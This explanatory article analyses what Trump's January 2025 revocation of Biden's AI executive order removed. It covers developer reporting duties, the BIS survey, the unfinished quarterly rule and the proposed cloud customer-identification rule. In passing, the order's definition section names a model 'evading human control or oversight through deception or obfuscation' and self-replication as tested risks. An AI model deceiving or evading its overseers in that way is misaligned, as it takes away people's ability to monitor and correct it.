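# What the January 2025 revocation of the 2023 US AI executive order actually removed

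## The 2023 order and its revocation

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. The order, published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and most of them assign work to federal agencies. Section 4.2 was aimed at companies, and directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their training plans, security measures and safety tests, and to propose rules for cloud computing providers with foreign customers. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the White House. People who had followed the order closely immediately disagreed about how much the revocation had removed. The answer depends largely on what legal effect section 4.2 had by then.

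### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, issued without a vote in Congress. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a legal primer for Congress, such an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president directly or one that Congress has delegated by statute. In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's order for the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills during a labor dispute, because no law or constitutional provision authorized it. Trump's April 2020 order to keep meat processors running had a stronger legal basis because he invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense.

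A president usually needs authority from a statute to require something of a private company. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the reports from model developers, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the cloud rules. Whether the DPA authorizes the government to require AI safety reports is legally disputed.

Executive orders stay in force after the president who signed them leaves office, but a successor can revoke them with a signature. Richards gives the example of a notice telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can end such a cycle by writing an order's terms into statute, as it did with certain sanctions on Russia, but it never did so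 for the 2023 order. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reports that Washington had struggled to advance any AI legislation.

Revoking an executive order does not by itself undo what agencies have already done under it. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking, he separately instructed agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented those orders. Trump signed a second AI order three days after the first for the same reason.

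### The order's technical vocabulary

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. The order used operations per second, a measure of speed, only to describe the capacity of computing clusters. Compute is useful to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. Biden set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for most models.

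The order defined red-team testing as an organized attempt to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Testers acting as adversaries might try to get a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, or check whether it can find a way to break into a piece of software. The definition also covered discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior, which can occur without deliberate misuse.

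The order's central term was "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it is useful across a wide range of contexts. What makes it "dual-use" is the last condition. The model must perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples of the danger:

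- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The weapons and cyberattack examples concern people who misuse a model, while the example about human control concerns danger from the model's own behavior, which AI safety researchers had long discussed. A model with a dangerous ability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards that made the public version refuse to help.

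The order defined a dual-use foundation model by what it could do, but the interim reporting threshold was based on how much computation went into the model. The order reconciled the two by requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential" dual-use foundation models. A company could therefore have to report before anyone had shown that its model was dangerous.

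### What the order contained

The order set out eight principles and then assigned tasks to carry them out. Section 4 covered safety and security, and section 5 covered innovation and competition, including visas for AI specialists. Later sections covered workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and relations with other countries. Section 12 created a White House council to coordinate the work.

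A typical provision gave a named official a deadline for producing something. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for red-team testing. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage cybersecurity risks from AI. The Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

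Some of these assignments had consequences outside government. For example, agencies that fund life-science research were to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a federal screening framework, and officials were to take steps toward making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. But only section 4.2 called for duties on cloud providers and on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It stated that the Commerce Secretary "shall require" reports from those developers and from owners of large computing clusters, whereas for cloud providers the Secretary was to "propose regulations". The section gave no official the power to delay or forbid a model's release.

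This is why Axios (2024), looking ahead to a second Trump term, could write that the order "largely did not aim to regulate the private sector" and expect a rebrand more than a repeal. It named the reporting requirement and procurement as the two places where Trump might make real changes.

### From campaign promise to revocation

Trump revoked the order more than a year after promising to do so. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he pledged to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech "on Day One" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) adopted the pledge in its platform of 8 July: "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". The party also accused the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The pledge appears in the platform's chapter on the economy, between paragraphs on cryptocurrency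 and space, and AI is not among the twenty headline promises.

Neither Trump's quoted remarks in Iowa nor the platform mentioned safety reports from developers. Some observers expected the order's security provisions to survive. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, said in TIME's *What Donald Trump's Win Means For AI* that it would not be surprising if a new Trump order kept or even expanded some of those provisions.

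On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order, item (ggg) on the list, was revoked whole, with no exception for section 4.2 and no wind-down period. The statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason that concerns AI. Trump directed the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review what agencies had done under all the revoked orders and to take steps to rescind, replace or amend those actions.

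On the same day, Trump also froze pending regulations across the government. The freeze stopped agencies from proposing new rules or finishing old ones until the new administration had reviewed them, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's director, Eric Gastfriend, told Fortune (2025) that agencies had already stopped work on Biden's AI policies by the time the next order appeared.

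That next order, Executive Order 14179 of 23 January (*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025), made "America's global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. Trump instructed three advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify anything that might obstruct that goal. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as the law allowed. If that took time, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order set no end date for the review. The 180 days that some accounts attach to it were for a separate task, writing a new AI action plan.

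### Symbol or loss

Several observers thought the revocation changed little. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." The agencies had written their reports, and anyone could use them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact". The law firm Mintz (2025) called it "to some degree a symbolic first move", but added that it left companies unsure which existing requirements still stood.

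Others focused on what developers no longer had to do. Axios (2025) agreed that agencies had already carried out much of the order, but said the requirement to share safety-test results "is now gone". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also reported that this requirement had ended. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) described the repeal as reversing the infrastructure Biden had built for testing frontier models. On this view, the government had given up its only way of seeing what the leading companies were building. The judgment later became harsher. By May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) called the revocation the first step in a year spent dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" of the Biden administration.

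The two camps were mostly talking about different parts of the order. Givens's remark fairly describes the reports and guidelines, but not the reporting duty, which developers owed "on an ongoing basis" and so could not complete. The claim about a lost window is also too broad. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a testing body that the Commerce Department set up in 2023, had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it outlasted the order. TIME had noted months earlier that most leading companies had also promised, at a summit in Seoul, to share safety-test information with governments, which might soften the effect of a repeal. The revocation removed the compulsory reporting channel. It is harder to say how much information had come through that channel, since The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that little was publicly known about how those confidential exchanges worked.

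### Four kinds of legal status

Early accounts disagree about whether developers' reporting duty existed. The Philadelphia Inquirer described it as in effect until the day of the revocation. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote of "theoretical requirements", because Commerce had proposed a rule in September 2024 and never made it final. Both descriptions have some basis. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already put the duty into effect through a mandatory survey in January 2024, and the September proposal would have made it a regular quarterly obligation.

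A duty was in force if a company could have broken it on 19 January 2025. The reporting duty is the one duty in the 2023 order that might meet this test, and revoking the order removed the presidential instruction it was based on.

A proposed duty is one contained in a draft rule that an agency has published for comment. It binds nobody until the agency makes the rule final. The quarterly reporting rule and the rules for cloud providers were both still proposals in January 2025, so their loss relieved no company of a legal obligation. It removed the possibility that they would become binding, and how much that matters depends on how likely the rules were to become final and in what form.

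Revoking the order did not withdraw the reports, guidelines and tools that agencies had already delivered, such as NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI. However, the review that Trump ordered on 23 January gave agencies a reason to withdraw or rewrite such work.

A policy intention is a goal, or a task that an agency has yet to carry out. The order's intentions included its eight principles and the tasks with deadlines after the inauguration, such as issuing guidance by June 2025 on labeling the government's own AI-generated content. Intentions can considerably influence what a government does next, but these did not require developers or cloud providers to do anything.

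## What the legal texts required of model developers

Section 4.2(a) of the 2023 order directed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports from companies within 90 days. It did not instruct the companies themselves, so no developer could violate it directly. Developers had a legal duty only to the extent that Commerce created one. Commerce created a one-time duty through the 2024 survey and proposed a permanent one through the quarterly rule.

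### What the Secretary had to ask for

The text in the Federal Register has separate provisions for developers and for owners of computing clusters. A company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to supply information on:

- its current and planned work on training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected training against "sophisticated threats";
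- who owned and who held the model weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone with a copy and suitable hardware run the model), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's results on those tests.

The section required companies to report red-team test results but did not require them to run any tests, so a developer that had never checked its model for biological risks could truthfully report that it had no results. The requirement referred to tests based on guidance from NIST, which NIST had not yet written. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-team testing they had conducted in four areas: helping non-state actors obtain or use biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence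 real or virtual events, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself.

The interim list was also narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its four areas left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the evasion of human control, all of which the definition included.

The provision on computing clusters applied more broadly but required less reporting. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Owners had to report whether or not they trained models, so a firm that only rented out computers could be covered. They did not have to report anything about safety unless they were also model developers.

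### The thresholds

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and clusters were large enough that companies had to report them, and to update the criteria regularly. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Biden set interim thresholds that applied until the Secretary defined the criteria.

A general model crossed the reporting threshold if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. A computing cluster was reportable if its machines sat in a single data center, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about eleven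 and a half days. Real training runs are slower, so the cluster threshold roughly covered facilities that could train a reportable general model within weeks.

The interim threshold applied to any model that "was trained" with the specified amount of computation. Read literally, this covers a model only after the computation has taken place, when a report on the company's plans would come too late. But section 4.2(a) required companies to report planned activities, which suggests that the threshold also covered models not yet trained. BIS later wrote its proposed rule so that planned training runs clearly counted.

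### How the survey turned the instruction into a duty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had the power to require companies to answer questions. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Barack Obama delegated this authority to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and the department delegated it to BIS. In 2015, BIS completed its regulations for industrial surveys, known as Part 702. Despite the legal dispute, BIS acted on the view that this authority covers safety tests on AI models.

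BIS issued its AI survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. It sent the questionnaire only to companies that it believed were building potential dual-use foundation models or had plans to build them. The public learned little about the survey at the time. The White House said that month that Commerce had started to require reports on the most powerful models and large clusters. After BIS described the survey in its September proposal, a legal commentary, Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, concluded that the White House had apparently been referring to it. Companies were required to respond, although another commentary, Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*, called it a "pilot survey", which might suggest that participation was optional.

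Part 702, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires "every person who receives a survey" to return a complete and adequate response by the date in the accompanying letter. A company can ask for more time, but the original deadline still applies while BIS considers the request, and extensions are generally for no more than two weeks. A nondisclosure agreement with a customer or supplier does not excuse a company from responding. BIS may exempt some recipients, including firms with no physical presence in the United States and firms that have been in business for less than a year, so a newly founded AI laboratory could have asked for an exemption.

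If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena for the information. If the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply. Willful failure to respond is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, so the survey presumably got its force from the possible court order and prison term.

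BIS must keep all answers confidential unless the Under Secretary for Industry and Security decides that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully ignores a survey.

By September 2024, Commerce had collected initial responses to its survey from major developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. So the survey created a real duty, and at least some companies had met it.

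But the duty applied only to those who received the questionnaire, so a company that BIS had overlooked did not have to come forward, even if its models were above the threshold. Part 702 also does not require a company to update an answer that was complete when it was sent. Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", whereas a survey covers one moment. BIS could have sent further surveys or used the questionnaire to ask for later updates, but the September proposal suggests that it did neither. The proposal mentions a single survey, and it lists the reporting of changes since that survey among the new rule's requirements for companies.

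### The proposed quarterly rule

BIS published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and gave the public until 11 October to comment. It would have added section 702.7 to the survey regulations, requiring companies above the thresholds to identify themselves without waiting for BIS to find them.

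Anyone conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months would first have had to notify BIS by email by the next quarterly date (15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January). Each notice would have had to list the activities planned for the following six months, so a notice sent on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, intending to train a model was enough to trigger the duty.

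This notice would have contained little about safety. BIS would have replied with detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct any notice or answer that BIS found incomplete. It would have had seven days to respond to a request for clarification, though it could have asked for more time.

The questions had to cover the three subjects in Biden's order: training, weights and red-team results. BIS added a fourth, covering "Other information pertaining to the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models" and activities or risks that raise national security concerns. The order's text contains no such item, although the introduction to the proposal presents it as part of section 4.2(a)(i) of the order. The addition would have let BIS ask about deception, chemical weapons or anything else missing from the interim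 list of tests, and ask a company why it had not run a particular test.

A company would have had to keep reporting after its training run ended. For seven quarters after any quarter with reportable activity, it would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report. It could then have stopped until it again planned something above the thresholds.

BIS defined the people covered broadly, to include US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under US law, together with its foreign branches. Its definition of a company included universities and research centers, and its definition of training included fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training run. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so developers could not halve their totals by counting it as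 one.

The proposal kept the main threshold for models but changed others:

| | Interim threshold in the 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
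| Cluster network | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

Most of the changes to the cluster definition would have reduced the number of clusters covered. A cluster with network links of 200 gigabits per second met the order's definition but not the proposed one. The proposed definition also excluded sparsity from the speed calculation. Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers sometimes quote speeds that assume it, which can be twice the ordinary figure. Without it, a cluster would have needed more chips to qualify. Dropping the single-site condition would have expanded coverage, because machines in several buildings could count as one cluster if the connections between them were fast enough.

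BIS gave no date for the separate survey of biological models. If it had made the quarterly rule final and done nothing else, a biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have exceeded Biden's threshold but not been covered by the quarterly rule.

BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. If there were 15, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of work for one full-time employee. This is little work for companies of that size. BIS seems to have worried more about security. It described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

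Almost all of that information would have come from the companies. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the think tank IAPS, recommended adding a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and outside parties. Without one, BIS would have had few ways to notice that a company had left something out.

Enforcement may also have had a gap. The penalties in Part 702 apply to people who fail to answer a survey or request they have received. The proposal added a duty to send quarterly notices but did not amend the penalties section, so those penalties might not have applied to a company that never sent its first notice. BIS could have closed this gap by sending the company a request for information, but only if it already knew the company was over the threshold.

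Companies would not have needed permission to train or release a model. A developer could have sent its notice and started training the same day. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer described the order as making companies share details of their systems before releasing them to the public. Companies would normally have done so by reporting planned training, but neither the order nor the proposal tied a report to a release date, so a company could have released a model while BIS was still waiting for its test results.

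### Where this stood on 20 January 2025

BIS had intended to finish the rule but had not done so when Trump took office. The reporting rule was already at the "Final Rule Stage" in the Biden administration's last regulatory agenda, a list of the rules that agencies are working on, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). Because the rule was not in force, companies did not owe BIS the notice it would have required on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation.

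This helps explain why the Associated Press described the reporting duty as in effect while Americans for Responsible Innovation called it theoretical. The Associated Press was looking at the order and Biden's use of the DPA to compel companies, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation focused on the unfinished rule and did not mention the 2024 survey.

Whether the reporting duty was in effect or only theoretical depended on the company's situation. A company that received the survey in January 2024 and ignored it would still have been in breach of Part 702 on 19 January 2025, and BIS could have sent it a subpoena, so the duty was in effect for that company. If a company had instead answered the survey fully and then, in December 2024, started a new training run above 10^26 operations without telling anyone, it would probably have broken no rule unless BIS had sent it a further request.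 Its duty to keep reporting was therefore theoretical. Since the major developers had apparently responded to the survey, most of the companies that mattered were probably closer to this second case.

The Associated Press was right that the government had used compulsion, but the phrase "in effect" suggests a steady flow of mandatory reports that the published rules did not yet require. Americans for Responsible Innovation correctly described the quarterly system but left out that companies had already been legally required to answer.

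The revocation also left more legal authority in place than either description implies. Trump cancelled the instruction to the Secretary but not the provisions that made the survey binding: Part 702, Obama's 2012 delegation and the DPA itself. BIS could have sent AI developers a new questionnaire the following week, under the same penalties, if the new administration had wanted it to. BIS had also cited the DPA and the 2012 delegation, along with Biden's order, as authority for the proposed rule. The revocation removed the requirement that BIS use these powers, and with it the promise of continuing reports.

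Trump's regulatory freeze, signed the same day, was a separate obstacle to the AI reporting rule. The memorandum, *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (Federal Register, 2025), required an official whom Trump had appointed or designated to approve each new rule. Agencies also had to withdraw unpublished rules that they had already sent for publication, and to consider a 60-day delay for published rules that had not taken effect. *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (Vaeth, 2025), issued by the acting director of the White House budget office, gave agencies further guidance on such delays. The AI reporting rule had no effective date to delay, so the freeze meant only that BIS could not finalize it without approval from the new administration.

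Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the rule was unlikely to be approved, at least in its existing form, because some Republicans in Congress had objected to this use of the Defense Production Act.

### After the revocation

BIS does not appear to have published a notice ending the 2024 survey, and it may not have needed one. A BIS survey normally carries an expiry date on its cover page, and there is little left to cancel once the recipients have answered. The freeze memorandum also authorized the budget office to review pending collections of information, so the administration could stop further questionnaires without making a rule. The survey most likely ended informally. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, career officials generally expect to stop new work under a repealed order and to resume normal operations only after the new administration reaffirms a program.

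The spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the first of Trump's second term, still listed the proposed rule at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The same agenda included a plan to rescind another Biden-era AI policy, the "diffusion" rule on exports of advanced chips, so BIS had updated at least some of its AI entries. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that an executive order Trump signed on 31 January 2025 generally bars agencies from issuing a regulation that is missing from the latest agenda, so keeping the entry preserved the option of finishing the rule. The entry is weak evidence that anyone planned to finish it, since it may have remained only because nobody removed it.

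The AI reporting rule's status in 2026 is less clear. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of Commerce's 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not mention it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. This omission is weak evidence, because the firm's summary of the 2025 agenda, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also left the rule out when it was certainly on the agenda. The firm covers regulations that affect international trade and may have considered this one irrelevant to its clients.

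In February 2026, the unofficial tracking site FR Tracker listed only the original proposal under *Docket No. 240905-0231*, with no final rule or notice of withdrawal. In July 2026, Part 702 in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still ended at section 702.6. BIS had never added section 702.7, which would have contained the quarterly duty.

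## What the legal texts required of cloud providers

A foreign developer can rent chips for a large training run from an American company without any chip leaving the United States. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring US cloud providers to check the identity of foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order added reports on foreign customers' training runs and duties concerning foreign resellers, which rent computing capacity from a US provider and rent it out again. Commerce put the requirements from both orders into one proposed rule in January 2024, but that rule has never bound any provider.

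### The 2021 order and the 2023 addition

Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order was about hackers and did not mention AI. Foreign hackers were renting US servers, then moving to new ones and destroying the evidence before investigators could obtain records. Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers and keep records on them. The *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) said that the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". The law firm Wiley pointed out in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the requirements depended on Commerce implementing the order, and that they could expand the government's ability to track internet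 users.

The 180 days ran out in July 2021. That September, Commerce published an advance notice asking for ideas. It still had no proposed rule when Biden signed the 2023 order.

Biden's order, sent to Congress as House Document 118-75 (2023), gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring reports on foreign training runs and 180 days to propose one requiring identity checks by foreign resellers. Because the order only required Commerce to propose these rules, cloud companies did not have to give the government information about their customers under it until Commerce finalized them.

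Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The relevant emergency, first declared in 2015, concerns malicious cyber activity. Biden therefore asked for reports only on large models that someone could use for such activity. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's size conditions. The lower threshold for biological models did not apply to these reports, so a foreign laboratory could have used 10^24 operations on rented US chips to train a model on virus sequences without triggering one.

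### Who counted as a provider

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) covered US persons who offer "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. Free trials and the rental of whole physical machines also counted. An ordinary chatbot subscription would not have counted, because the subscriber cannot install other software on the company's servers.

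The proposal defined a US person as broadly as the later quarterly rule for developers did, including the foreign branches of American companies. It gave American resellers the same duties as the providers they rented from. The duties depended on who ran the service or where it was run, not on who made the chips. A Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them out from its own building in Malaysia would have had no duties, even if all its customers were Chinese.

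### What a provider had to record

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. Before opening an account, it had to find out whether the customer and all the customer's beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who holds at least 25 percent of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. If everyone was a US person, the provider had nothing more to do. Otherwise it had to record:

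- the customer's name and address, the places from which it would use the service and, for a company, its beneficial owners and the jurisdiction where it was organized;
- its means and source of payment, email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which it used or managed the account, with dates and times.

The provider had to verify the customer's identity, through documents or by other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

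Providers would have kept most of these records themselves. Each year, a provider would have sent Commerce a certification explaining how it checked customers, how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, and what tools it used to detect large training runs. The government would have received individual customers' details mainly when investigators asked for them or when a customer trained a large model. If a provider had a good program for preventing abuse, Commerce could have exempted it from the identification rules, but not from reporting training runs.

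### What triggered a training-run report

A provider had to report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a covered model. Commerce borrowed its definition of knowledge from export control law, where it includes awareness that something is highly probable. A provider could not have avoided the duty by never asking what a very large order was for. The text contained no compute threshold, because Commerce planned to set the technical criteria in separate interpretive rules.

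In one of Commerce's examples, a US company invested in a foreign AI developer partly by giving it cloud credits. The investment was reportable if the company had reason to believe that the developer would spend the credits on training a covered model. In another, a project that began below the criteria for a covered model became reportable if later changes to the training gave the provider reason to believe that the model would meet them.

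The report had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It also had to describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any security incidents in the previous four years that had exposed its weights or source code. It did not have to include red-team results or describe the model's capabilities. Commerce could ask follow-up questions about national security risks, but a cloud provider often knows little about a customer's model beyond how much computing it uses.

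### A Shanghai company rents chips in Virginia

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, with the interim threshold from Biden's order. A company in Shanghai wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on a large cluster in Virginia. It rents the chips from a Singapore reseller that has an account with a US cloud provider.

| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March, before the account opens | Reseller | Records and verifies the company's identity, owners, payment details and contacts |
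| 1 April | Company and reseller | Sign a contract for the training run |
| By 16 April | Reseller | Reports the company and the planned run to the US provider |
| By 1 May | US provider | Files the reseller's report with Commerce |
| Within 15 days of any request from Commerce | US provider | Files a follow-up report |

If the company had rented directly from the US provider, Commerce would have received the report by 16 April. Because the company went through a reseller, Commerce might have waited a month. A cluster with the order's minimum capacity, 10^20 operations per second, would take about 23 days to complete this run at full theoretical speed. Real runs are slower, but a somewhat larger cluster could have nearly finished the training before Commerce learned of it.

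The system also depended on what the reseller knew. If the Shanghai company had lied about its purpose or divided the work between two resellers, a reseller might have seen only a customer renting a lot of chips. A reseller that knew about the run and kept quiet risked losing its business, because once the US provider had evidence of the violation, it had to demand a correction and suspend the reseller's service if it did not comply.

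### Special measures and penalties

A reported training run could have gone ahead without Commerce's approval. But the proposal included "special measures" for cutting off customers, which came from Trump's 2021 order. The Secretary could forbid providers to open or maintain accounts for a named foreign person or for customers in a named country, or could attach conditions to those accounts.

The Secretary could impose a measure only in response to malicious cyber activity that used US cloud services. For an individual or company, the Secretary needed reasonable grounds to find a pattern of such activity. For a country, a significant number of people there had to be using US services for it, or supplying services that others used for it. Training a powerful model was not a sufficient reason. The Secretary also had to consult other departments and consider whether the measure would put US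 providers at a serious competitive disadvantage. Providers then had at least 180 days to comply, so the measure would have been of little use against a training run lasting a few months. Commerce could also have reviewed a transaction under its existing powers over information technology deals.

The penalties were much heavier than those for ignoring the 2024 survey. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A provider that failed to report a $100 million training contract could have faced a $200 million penalty. Willful violations carried fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

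### The objections and Commerce's replies

In the preamble to its 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, the Bureau of Industry and Security responds to 21 comments on the 2021 advance notice. The commenters wrote two years before Biden's order, so they discussed identity checks and special measures, not reports on AI training.

Most commenters expected the rules to be a burden, and many worried about the cost of compliance. Providers had no common practice to build on, and usually asked new customers for little more than an email address and a payment method. Commerce acknowledged that at least some providers would face new costs. In response, it let each provider fit its program to its size, services and risks, and offered an exemption to those that already worked to prevent abuse.

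On privacy, some commenters wanted assurance that the rules would be consistent with European and Californian data protection law, and others feared that the rules would disrupt negotiations over cross-border data flows. Commerce answered that those laws either did not protect the information or exempted it. This is a fairly weak reply to a concern about collecting identity documents and internet addresses from foreign customers who are not suspected of any wrongdoing.

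Commenters also warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers in other countries. Commerce said it had tried to keep costs to US businesses down, and it made competitive harm one of the factors the Secretary must consider. The same objection applies to the training reports that Biden added later, because a foreign developer that wanted to avoid them could have rented similar Nvidia chips from a non-American company.

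Some commenters thought the requirements would be ineffective because skilled hackers can evade identity checks. This objection is strong when a hacker needs one cheap server for a few days, but weaker for training runs above 10^26 operations, because a customer using thousands of expensive chips for weeks is much harder to overlook.

### What the revocation removed and what it left

Trump's revocation of the 2023 order ended the Commerce Department's instruction to seek reports on foreign training runs and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers. These requirements did not yet bind cloud providers because the rule was still a proposal, which also fell under Trump's regulatory freeze.

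Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order, which still directs Commerce to propose the identity checks and special measures that make up most of the 2024 text. The order also authorizes the Secretary to use the president's emergency powers to carry out its purposes. Commerce could probably use that authority to justify checks by resellers, since the order specifically states that resellers help hackers avoid detection. Training-run reports would be harder to justify under the order, which never mentions AI. But the emergency-powers statute is unchanged, and a president could restore the mandate for those reports with another order.

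The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the U.S. Department of Commerce's rule as a proposal in March 2025, and it apparently still is one. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Such a bill would be less necessary if providers already had to report foreign training runs.

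### Later measures on remote access

Under Trump, the government has addressed the problem mainly through export controls. But BIS has not treated cloud computing services as exports, so a Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one.

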